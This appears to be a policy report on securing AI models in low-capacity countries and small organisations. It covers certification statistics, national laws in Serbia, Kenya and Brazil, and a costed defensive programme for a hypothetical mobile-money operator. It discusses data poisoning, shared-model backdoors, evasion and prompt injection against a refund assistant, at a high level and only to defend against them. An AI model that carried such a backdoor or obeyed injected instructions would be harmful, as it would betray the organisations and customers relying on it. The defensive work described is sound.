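Certificate counts roughly indicate where auditors have information security experience. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certification company's summary of ISO's annual count, gives 96,709 valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates worldwide. The table adds approximate populations for four countries in the Americas.

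| Country | Certificates, 2024 | Population | Certificates per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,260 | 340 million | 12.5 |
| Canada | 354 | 41 million | 8.6 |
| Mexico | 475 | 131 million | 3.6 |
| Brazil | 373 | 212 million | 1.8 |

Brazil has certifiers despite its low ISO/IEC 27001 figure. It had 18,536 certificates for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, or about 50 for every ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, compared with about seven in the US. A Brazilian lender could therefore find a certifier easily, but might struggle to find an auditor who has assessed many information security systems, let alone any that cover a fraud model.

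Africa, Oceania and South America have even fewer certificates. *The impact of ISO/IEC 27001 certification on digital trade*, by Wu, Liu and Niu, puts their combined share at less than 3% of the world total in 2023. Subtracting the paper's percentages for the other regions from 100% leaves about 2.1%, or some 1,700 certificates.

The growth figures are much less reliable. ISO counted 47,291 certificates in 2023, so the total appears to have doubled in a year. But Bright Defense's *ISO 27001* (2026), a vendor's guide, says ISO switched from voluntary submissions by certifiers to a central database, IAF CertSearch. Wu and colleagues replaced ISO's 2023 figure for China with one from the Chinese regulator, which brought that year's world total to 83,016 and growth in 2024 to 16%.

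The IAF CertSearch database also has gaps. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not require certifiers to use it (*No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*). A government should therefore not cite a rise in its certificate count since 2023 as proof that security has improved.

### Serbia

Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, has modelled its information security law on NIS 2. Its parliament adopted the law on 22 October 2025, according to CEE Legal Matters' *New Law on Information Security (Part I)*, and it entered into force on 31 October. Five EU member states had still not transposed the directive in March 2026.

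BDK Advokati's *New cybersecurity law enters into force in Serbia* notes that the country already had a cybersecurity law dating from January 2016, half a year before the EU's first directive on the subject. The new law covers more organisations, divides them into essential and important as NIS 2 does, and adds duties on risk assessment, protective measures and incident reporting. Serbia also ranks among the ten countries with the most certificates for ISO 22301, the business continuity standard, so some Serbian organisations already have recovery plans that outsiders have audited.

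Organisations have 18 months to comply, until late April 2027 if the period runs from the law's entry into force. However, Karanovic & Partners' *From NIS2 to Serbia* reports that some duties will not apply until the authorities adopt by-laws. According to NALED's *What Does the New Law on Information Security Bring?*, the first by-laws will set the criteria for which organisations are covered, and the risk assessment method will come later. A Serbian power company may therefore have to start assessing its risks before it knows the official method.

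The delay also gives the authorities a chance to improve on NIS 2, which does not mention data poisoning or evasion. A Serbian methodology could list both in a page or two, and the list would reach organisations that have no machine-learning specialist.

The *Law on Information Security* (2026), in the English text on the website of the telecoms regulator, RATEL, puts the central bank, the security services and the ministries of defence, internal affairs and foreign affairs in a separate category of "independent" operators. A company that supplies a model to one of them should check which rules apply to the company and which apply to the operator.

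### Kenya

A company in Nairobi that labels X-rays for a German hospital is subject to Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019. The act requires safeguards for personal data and a report to the regulator within 72 hours if a breach creates a real risk of harm, but it has no specific rule on data poisoning.

Suppose the hospital removes everything that could identify the patients before it sends the X-rays, and an employee in Nairobi then labels tumours as healthy tissue. Removing those details protects the patients' privacy, but it may also mean that the images are no longer personal data. Kenya's data protection act would then not apply, so it would not protect the labels.

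Kenya has a national response team, which ITU helped to set up, as it did those in Uganda, Zambia, Burkina Faso and Montenegro. The company could ask the team for help after an attack, but only the German hospital has a clear reason to check beforehand how the company controls its labels.

### Brazil

Brazil published a national AI strategy in 2021. One of its nine themes is public security, which covers the use of AI in policing rather than the protection of models from attack. A strategy can direct research money and set priorities, but it does not require a retailer to test its fraud model.

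Brazil's financial regulators require banks to have a cybersecurity policy and set conditions for their use of cloud services, so a bank's supervisor can ask about its fraud model. A retailer with the same model has no such supervisor, although it must protect any personal data it uses. An AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 would add duties for high-risk systems, so organisations in Brazil should check its current status.

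### A small firm inside the EU

Suppose a Portuguese company with 18 staff and a turnover of €2 million sells water utilities a model that predicts pump failures. The company is too small to fall under NIS 2, although its customers are large enough. The AI Act has no size threshold, but its security duties would apply only if the system were high-risk.

The company can get help with incidents, unlike an organisation in one of the 55 countries without a national incident response team. Article 30 of NIS 2 lets organisations outside the directive's scope report incidents voluntarily, although the response team may deal with compulsory reports first. But the company lacks the staff for a second approver, because one developer collects the sensor data, labels the failures, trains the model and tests it. The company could ask an engineer at one of the utilities to approve changes to the labels,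 since the engineer would also know which pumps had really failed.

### Models and cloud services from abroad

Many organisations in these settings rent their models and computing power from foreign companies. This often makes them safer, because a large cloud provider has more security staff than most hospitals have employees and can correct a fault for all its customers at once.

A customer has little control over its cloud provider. A mobile-money operator that spends $3,000 a month on cloud services will probably have to accept the standard contract, which lacks the clauses on old versions, logs and notice of updates that the operator would need after an attack. If the provider ignores the operator's questions, a regulator in the operator's country may have no power over a company with no office there.

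Foreign services can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to security, such as sanctions, a damaged undersea cable or a fall in the local currency that doubles the bill. The operator therefore needs a fallback it can run itself, even if this is only a set of rules for holding unusually large transfers for review.

Dependence on a shared model is harder to notice. If six of a country's ten lenders fine-tune the same free model, a single backdoor could affect all six. Each lender might reasonably rate the risk as low for itself, but the central bank would care much more about six lenders failing in the same week. The central bank can identify shared models by asking every lender for the name and version of its base model, which takes no expertise in machine learning.

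### Data that few people can read

Reviewers can only recognise a false medical answer if they can read it. Suppose a health ministry fine-tunes an assistant on 40,000 questions and answers in a local language that only two of its staff read. If one of them writes the answers and the other approves them, checking stops whenever either is on leave, and an attacker needs to bribe only those two people to poison the data.

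A small dataset does have one advantage. If a simple backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found, those examples are a larger share of a small dataset and therefore easier to find. If 250 of the 40,000 answers are poisoned, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 250/40,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 85%

Reviewing 300 answers at a minute each takes five hours. If the reviewer recognises only half of the poisoned answers, the chance of finding at least one is 61%. A sample of the same size from 10 million documents would have less than a 1% chance of containing a poisoned one.

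The ministry should not rely on this too heavily, because an attacker who wants to change the answer to one question may need far fewer examples. With 20 poisoned answers, the chance that the sample contains any of them falls to 14%. The ministry would do better to check every answer about doses and sample the rest.

Machine translation lets more people take part in a review, but it may turn an unusual trigger phrase into ordinary wording or introduce a mistake. It is safer to use it to choose which answers a fluent reader should check than to replace that reader.

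A supplier's test results are also less useful for languages the supplier did not test. If testers sent an assistant 300 malicious messages in English and none succeeded, that is weak evidence of how the assistant would handle such messages in Somali or Quechua. A buyer can translate 50 of the messages and repeat the test. One success would be enough to show that the English result does not hold in that language. If none succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would still be about 6%.

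### Duties imposed by foreign customers

A supplier outside the EU may find its most detailed security rules in its customers' contracts. For the Nairobi company, a German hospital's terms on labels could be far more specific than anything in Kenyan law. Such contracts can bring good practice to places where no supervisor requires it.

Suppose a company has eight European customers, and each sends a security questionnaire that takes 15 hours a year to answer. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate might make all 120 hours unnecessary. The invented figures below compare that saving with an annual audit fee of $8,000.

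| | Cost of an hour's work | Saving from 120 hours | Saving minus audit fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in Nairobi | $12 | $1,440 | −$6,560 |
| Company in Munich | $70 | $8,400 | +$400 |

Audit fees do not necessarily fall in proportion to local wages, so a certificate that pays for itself in Munich may not do so in Nairobi unless it leads to new contracts. Customers could help by agreeing on one questionnaire or sharing the cost of an audit.

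A labelling company's contracts can also conflict. One hospital may require the company to report suspected tampering within 24 hours, while another forbids it to tell anyone else about incidents in that hospital's work. If the same employee labelled X-rays for both, the company might have to break one contract to honour the other. It should ask every customer for the right to warn others without naming the hospital where the problem began.

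A foreign customer also mainly protects its own interests. The German hospital has no particular reason to care whether the company uses a second approver for a clinic in Kisumu. The clinic benefits only if the company applies the same control to all its work, which may be simpler than running two procedures.

### The case for adopting the frameworks unchanged

Attackers use the same techniques everywhere, so a fraud-detection model in Dhaka needs much the same protection as one in Dublin. A government that adopts an existing framework gets tested wording, training material and a supply of foreign auditors. Its exporters get a certificate that foreign customers already recognise, whereas with a local standard each exporter would have to persuade its customers that the standard was as good, even if it was. A country such as Serbia, which will have to adopt EU law if it joins the EU, would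 have to do the work twice if it wrote different rules now.

The main evidence on trade comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared countries' ISO/IEC 27001 certificate counts over time with their cross-border trade in digitally delivered services. Countries with more certificates tended to trade more. The link was stronger in developing countries than in developed ones, and was also notable in countries outside RCEP, a large Asia-Pacific trade agreement. One explanation is that a certificate matters most where buyers have little confidence in local regulation.

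This study warrants caution, partly because ISO funded it and three master's students carried it out. A country that sells more digital services also has more customers who ask for certificates, so trade may lead to certification as well as result from it. Within China, the link was weaker in less developed provinces than in richer ones. Most importantly, the study measured trade rather than security, and a certificate could help a company win contracts even if its model remained easy to evade.

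### The case for adapting them locally

A law copied from elsewhere may not cover the organisations that matter most. For example, a government that copied the size thresholds and list of sectors in NIS 2 could leave out a mobile-money operator with 40 staff, a turnover of €6 million and half a million customers who receive their wages through it. A successful attack on that operator would do more harm than one on most of the companies the law covered. A threshold based on the number of customers would suit the country better.

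Copied duties can also be impossible to carry out. An early warning within 24 hours is useless if no team exists to receive it, and the threat of a fine has little effect without inspectors. Organisations may then produce documents that nobody reads. ITU advises governments to prioritise high-impact activities over "surface-level documents or campaigns". A country with five inspectors might do better to require and check three controls than to require ten measures without checking any. NIST encourages this kind of selection in the AI RMF.

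The main objection to adapting these frameworks locally is that it takes expertise. A ministry without specialists may leave out the wrong controls or give in to companies that want fewer duties. An exporter may also have to comply with both the local rules and its foreign customers' rules. The case for adapting the frameworks is therefore stronger for deciding who is covered and which duties come first than for rewriting the technical controls.

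### The case for pooling capacity regionally

Specialists in attacks on AI are expensive, and a small country may not need them every week. Suppose six neighbouring countries each have four suspected attacks on models a year, and a two-person team takes two weeks to investigate each one. A national team would be busy for eight weeks a year, and a single team shared by all six countries for 48. Even with a second shared team to keep urgent cases from waiting, the region would need only a third as many specialists. They would also see 24 cases a year between them, instead of four, and would learn faster.

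Countries already cooperate regionally on conventional security. ITU reports that some take part in regional response teams for the financial sector, and that 140 countries joined its regional exercises in 2023. Through the Cyber for Good project, 31 of the least developed countries received tools, services and training, according to ITU's *Year in review 2024*. A region could add a model-testing laboratory, a shared set of test attacks in local languages or a joint contract with a cloud provider. A joint contract would give, for example, twenty operators that each spend $3,000 a month more bargaining power than any of them has alone.

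Formal agreements do not guarantee much, however. The African Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it took effect only in 2023. When checking its data, ITU found many countries that had joined, or were joining, international agreements that their own official contacts for the index did not know about. Even the number of members is uncertain, since ITU reports 83 countries in regional associations of response teams in its summary and 115 in its main text.

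A shared team would also need permission to see logs that contain personal data or evidence of a government's own failures. If a backdoor in a widely used model affected all six countries at once, the team would have to choose whom to help first. Governments should agree on access to logs and the order of help before they need the team. Each would still want someone in its own country who can switch off a model and save the evidence.

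### What evidence would settle the dispute

Supporters of the three approaches disagree partly about facts that nobody has measured. The case for adoption depends on whether full certification makes models in these countries harder to attack, not just easier to sell. The case for adaptation depends on whether organisations carry out a short list of duties more reliably than a long one. The main uncertainty about pooling is whether a shared team can get access to a model and its logs quickly enough to limit the damage from an attack.

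A regional development bank could test all three approaches with 60 small lenders, assigning 20 at random to work towards ISO/IEC 27001 certification, 20 to follow a short local list of controls, and 20 to get help from a shared team. After a year, the same testers would attack every lender's fraud model and record how many altered applications got through, how long each lender took to notice and what the protection had cost. With only 20 lenders in each group, the study would detect large differences but could miss moderate ones. It would also provide little evidence about hospitals or power companies.

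Readers will not be able to answer these questions from the next edition of ITU's index if it again records only whether measures exist. ITU planned to collect the data between August and December 2026 and publish the report in late 2027, according to its *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026).

Governments can combine approaches. Current evidence best supports adopting international standards where foreign customers ask for them, because recognition is the standards' clearest benefit. Size thresholds and the order in which duties apply depend on local conditions, so governments have good reason to set those themselves. Pooling skills across countries makes most sense for those that each country needs only a few weeks a year, such as testing models and investigating poisoned data.

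## A reduced programme for an organisation with few security staff

A team of one or two people cannot work through the NIST framework's 72 subcategories, NIS 2's ten measures and ISO/IEC 27001's 93 controls, and without a national supervisor, nobody will tell it where to begin. *Proportionate Cybersecurity for Micro-SMEs* (2025) finds a similar gap inside the EU, where official guidance does not give the smallest firms a proportionate way to implement it.

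OWASP describes a "bare minimum start" in which an organisation lists its current and planned uses of AI, then identifies the threats to each use, the controls and who is responsible. The list may show that some uses are not worth defending, and OWASP points out that removing an unneeded AI component also removes its risks.

### What to do first

The team should begin with cheap measures that stop or limit several attacks, then add measures against a single severe risk, with two exceptions. A measure that others depend on has to come before them, so the inventory comes first. Protection against a severe risk also has to be ready before the system that creates the risk goes live.

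The table applies this rule to the mobile-money operator. Suppose the operator also plans an assistant, based on a rented language model, that reads customers' complaints and can refund up to $40 per complaint.

| Order | Measure | Smallest useful version | Helps against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One-page inventory | Every model, dataset, account and supplier, with who or what can change it | All attacks, indirectly |
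| 2 | Control of write access to training data | Only investigators set labels; a colleague checks 20 clearances before each retraining | Poisoning by staff, stolen accounts |
| 3 | Saved model versions | One a month for two years, stored where the training account cannot delete them | Poisoning, replacement of the model, ransomware |
| 4 | Frozen clean test set | 200 confirmed frauds and 5,000 undisputed transfers, never used for training | Poisoning, drift, labelling mistakes |
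| 5 | Incident contact list | One printed page | All attacks, by saving time |
| 6 | Manual fallback | A rule for holding suspicious transfers, and a named person who may switch off the model | Poisoning, evasion, loss of a cloud service |
| 7 | Limits on the language model | At most 50 refunds a day without a person's approval | Prompt injection |
| 8 | Supplier questionnaire | Six questions | Tampering at a supplier |

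The operator can copy the inventory table from *Small Business Cybersecurity* (Eliot, Marron and Thorn, 2026), a NIST draft for businesses with no employees besides the owner. The table's seven columns include each asset's owner, its location and whether multi-factor authentication is on. The operator needs to add an eighth column for who or what can change the asset.

Only 0.2% of transfers are fraudulent, so a random test set of 1,000 would contain about two frauds. The operator should therefore deliberately choose confirmed frauds for the test set. With 200 of them, a fall in the blocking rate from 80% to 60% means that the model blocks 120 instead of 160, which is easy to notice. With 20, it would block 12 instead of 16, and ordinary retraining might cause that. The operator also has to exclude these transfers from the training data, or the model could memorise them and keep a high score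 after an attack.

A saved model is much more useful if the team also keeps the code, configuration and training data that produced it. OWASP recommends tracking all four together so that a team can find a fault and roll back. NIST's *Small Business Quick-Start Guide* (2024) advises checking the integrity of backups before restoring them. For a model, this check should include running the saved version on the frozen test.

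The fallback rule must hold no more transfers than the available staff can review. The operator handles about 67,000 transfers a day. If the rule held 1% of them and each took three minutes to review, the reviews would take about 33 staff hours a day. Two reviewers working seven hours each could check 280 transfers, or about 0.4%. The operator should run the rule on last month's transfers to see how many it would have held.

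According to OWASP, an attacker can steal data through an agent that has three properties, and the assistant has all of them: it reads material from outsiders, has access to sensitive data and can send something out. The operator could remove the third by letting the assistant only draft refunds for staff to approve. If staff have no time to approve every refund, a daily cap at least limits the loss. The model normally misses about 800 frauds a month, or 27 a day, so a cap of 50 would rarely delay an honest customer. The cap should be set in the payment software rather than in the model's prompt.

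### Questions for suppliers and the contact list

The operator could send its cloud host and the provider of its language model these questions:

- Do you train on our data, and can we switch that off?
- Who on your staff can read or change our data and models?
- Will you warn us before you change a model, and how long can we keep using the old version?
- Which logs can we download, and how long do you keep them?
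- If you have a security certificate, does its scope include the service we use?
- Whom do we call about an attack at night, and how soon will they answer?

For other suppliers, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) links to ready-made questions for companies that manage a customer's IT. That guide is about attackers who use AI, so it does not replace the questions about models.

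A small customer may get no answers from its provider. CENTR's *ENISA's implementation guidance on NIS2 security measures*, a comment from an association of European domain registries, calls it somewhat paradoxical to advise organisations with little bargaining power to negotiate specific clauses. The operator can still record "unknown" and act on it. For example, if the provider will not promise notice of a new model version, the operator can run a short test of the assistant every Monday.

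NIST provides a contact table with rows for the business leader, a technical contact, the police, a lawyer, the bank and the insurer. The operator should add the cloud host's emergency number, the language-model provider, the person who can stop retraining and a deputy for each member of staff. If there is no national response team, the operator could add a regional team or a security company that has agreed in advance to take the call. The table should also show who does what.

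### What the programme costs and saves

All the figures in this costing are invented. An hour of staff time costs $15, and storage for the saved models costs $120 a year. The earlier estimate of a $48,000 loss from poisoning assumed that the operator had an older model to restore. Without one, it would need another month to clean the data and rebuild the model, which would add $32,000 and bring the loss to $80,000. The expected annual loss is therefore $4,000 at a 5% probability and $16,000 at 20%.

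The savings rest on these assumptions:

- Access limits and spot checks prevent three-quarters of poisoning attacks.
- The frozen test catches half of poisoned models before release.
- Saved versions avoid the extra month of rebuilding.
- The fallback avoids a week's added loss, and the contact list a day's.
- There is a 10% chance each year that someone tricks the assistant into 500 refunds overnight. The cap reduces that loss from $20,000 to $2,000.

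The last two columns show the annual saving minus the first-year cost if the operator adopted each measure alone.

| Measure | Hours | Cost | Net saving, poisoning at 5% | Net saving, poisoning at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 10 | $150 | −$150 | −$150 |
| Write access and spot checks | 26 | $390 | $2,610 | $11,610 |
| Saved versions | 10 | $270 | $1,330 | $6,130 |
| Frozen test set | 36 | $540 | $1,460 | $7,460 |
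| Contact list | 3 | $45 | $8 | $168 |
| Manual fallback | 40 | $600 | −$200 | $1,000 |
| Limits on the language model | 12 | $180 | $1,620 | $1,620 |
| Supplier questionnaire | 10 | $150 | −$150 | −$150 |
| **Total** | **147** | **$2,325** | | |

Controlling write access has the largest net saving at either probability. The cap on refunds drops from second place to fourth at the higher probability, because the frozen test and the saved versions become more valuable. The fallback does not pay for itself at 5% but does at 20%. Even at 5%, the operator could justify it as insurance against a foreign cloud provider cutting off the scoring service. The inventory and the questionnaire produce no measurable saving, but the operator needs the inventory to carry out the other measures and the questionnaire to learn which risks it cannot control itself.

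The net savings cannot be added up, because a poisoning attack that the spot checks prevent leaves nothing for the frozen test to catch. If the two work independently, 25% × 50% = 12.5% of attacks get past both. With an old model to restore and a week saved by the fallback, each of these costs $40,000 instead of $80,000. Leaving out the assistant, the other seven measures cost $2,145 and reduce the expected loss by:

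p × ($80,000 − 12.5% × $40,000) = p × $75,000

The seven measures therefore pay for themselves if the annual probability of poisoning, p, is above about 2.9%. If the frozen test caught nothing that the spot checks had missed, the threshold would rise only to 3.1%. If neither worked, it would be 5.4%, above the operator's low estimate. Confirming that the spot checks and the test can find false labels is therefore more useful than refining the other figures. A colleague could plant ten false labels in a copy of the data and see whether the spot checks and the test find them.

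Having a second person approve every clearance would take 100 hours a month and cost $18,000 a year, which is more than the whole expected loss even at 20%. A team of two can manage the monthly spot check, which takes 12 hours a year, although it is weaker against an investigator who falsifies only a few labels.

If defrauded customers bear the losses instead of the operator, almost no measure against poisoning pays for itself, and the operator has to justify these measures by the harm they would prevent to customers.

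The programme does little against evasion, so a sensible ninth measure is a daily limit on blocked transfers across linked accounts, which the operator can apply using records it already has.

### Growing into certification

The programme covers more of the security controls than of the management duties around them.

| Framework | Covered, at least in part | Left undone |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Inventory and third parties (Govern); security testing (Measure 2.7); switching off a system (Manage 2.4); incident plans (Manage 4.1) | Fairness, explanations, independent assessment and most consultation with affected people |
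| NIS 2 | (b) incidents, (c) continuity, (d) suppliers, (f) checks on effectiveness, (i) access and assets | Most of (a), (e), (g), (h) and (j); approval and training of the management body; reporting within 24 and 72 hours |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Controls on access, backups, suppliers, incident planning and contact with authorities | Scope, policy, formal risk assessment, Statement of Applicability, internal audit, management review and most other controls |

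The operator therefore should not claim to comply with any of the three. But from the start it can keep records that an auditor could use later, showing who ran each test, the date, the version tested, and what happened after a failure. The costing can become the first risk register once it has owners and criteria for accepting risk.

If a customer later asks for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the operator can define a scope that includes training and labelling, then compare its measures with Annex A. Reviewing the 93 controls at 20 minutes each would take 31 hours, before any work on the controls it needs. The internal audit is awkward for a team of two, because neither person should audit their own work. Two small companies could audit each other if they agree on confidentiality and are not competitors.

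Eliot and colleagues list, next to each starting action, what a business might do once it has more staff. For example, it might start with a simple spreadsheet of legal and contractual requirements and later replace it with a compliance tool. They do not intend the guide as compliance criteria, so it can help a business work towards certification but does not replace the standard.

### Which free resources to use

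NIST's small-business guides are the easiest to act on because they include tables to fill in and assume little technical knowledge. However, they cover conventional security. The quick-start guide lists signs of an incident such as lost access, a slow network and repeated failed logins, but a poisoned model might cause none of these. A team can use the guides for accounts, updates and backups, but needs other sources on attacks against models.

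OWASP's AI Exchange is the best next step for most teams. At more than 300 pages, it is too long for two people to read, but it includes a decision tree for finding the relevant threats, and anyone may copy its text without permission. It also divides the work according to how an organisation gets its model. An organisation that uses a hosted model still has to secure its own data, accounts, permissions and monitoring. One that trains a model is also responsible for the training data and pipeline. The operator does both, so it should assign responsibilities separately for the assistant and the fraud model. In August, OWASP also released a 2026 edition of its ten main risks for language models, which is a quicker introduction but does not cover fraud detectors.

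The AI RMF is more useful for deciding whom a system could harm and who should answer for it. According to NIST, an organisation can apply Map, Measure and Manage to a single system, so the operator could begin with the fraud model alone. NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps", which suits an experienced team, but a beginner has to decide which parts to use. NIST also plans to update the Playbook after it revises the AI RMF, so a small team should avoid basing much paperwork on the current wording.

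ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, describes the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI. In May, MITRE (2026) reported that a recent project had added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS does not rank them for a particular organisation. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in its note *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), recommends the catalogue for threat modelling because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". The operator could spend an hour every six months discussing one case study and what it would have done.

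ENISA's material is most useful to an organisation that has to comply with NIS 2 or satisfy a European customer. Besides its technical guidance, ENISA publishes a guide that matches the directive's duties to professional roles and their tasks. Two people cannot fill all the roles, but they can use the guide to find duties that neither has taken on.

### How small programmes fail

Published accounts of failed programmes in small organisations are scarce, so the examples here are hypothetical.

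Half a page that names the person who checks the 20 clearances would serve the operator better than a bank's security policy with the name changed. The bank's policy requires a data governance committee to approve each training set, and the operator has no such committee. Retraining would go ahead every month without approval, staff would learn that they can ignore the policy, and an auditor would find that the operator breaks its own rules. A good test of any sentence in a policy is whether someone can say who last did what it requires, and when.

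Failures in logging are harder to notice. If a new monitoring tool raises 40 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to investigate, one person will spend almost seven hours a day on them, which is a full-time job. Within a few weeks nobody reads them. The logs may still help a later investigation, but they no longer help anyone notice an attack. The operator should begin with a few alerts that require action, such as a fall of more than three points on the frozen test or a label change from an unfamiliar account. NIST suggests paying an outside company to monitor systems if staff cannot. That company will probably watch logins and network traffic, so the operator also has to send it the model's alerts and explain what they mean.

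A certificate can do harm by using up the budget. Suppose the operator pays $8,000 a year for audits that cover its office network and customer support but not the fraud model. The fee is more than three times the cost of the whole reduced programme. Customers see the certificate and stop asking questions, so the operator has less reason to protect the model. The nine-item checklist in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence for small business* could encourage this, because it gives a supplier's use of ISO/IEC 27001 or the AI RMF as an example of commitment to security. A buyer who uses the checklist should also ask for the scope statement and the latest test of the model.

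The programme may also depend on one person. If the only employee who knows how to restore a saved model resigns, the operator may be unable to use any of its 24 versions. Once a year, a colleague should restore one from the written instructions while the usual person watches without helping. The operator should then correct the instructions wherever the colleague got stuck.
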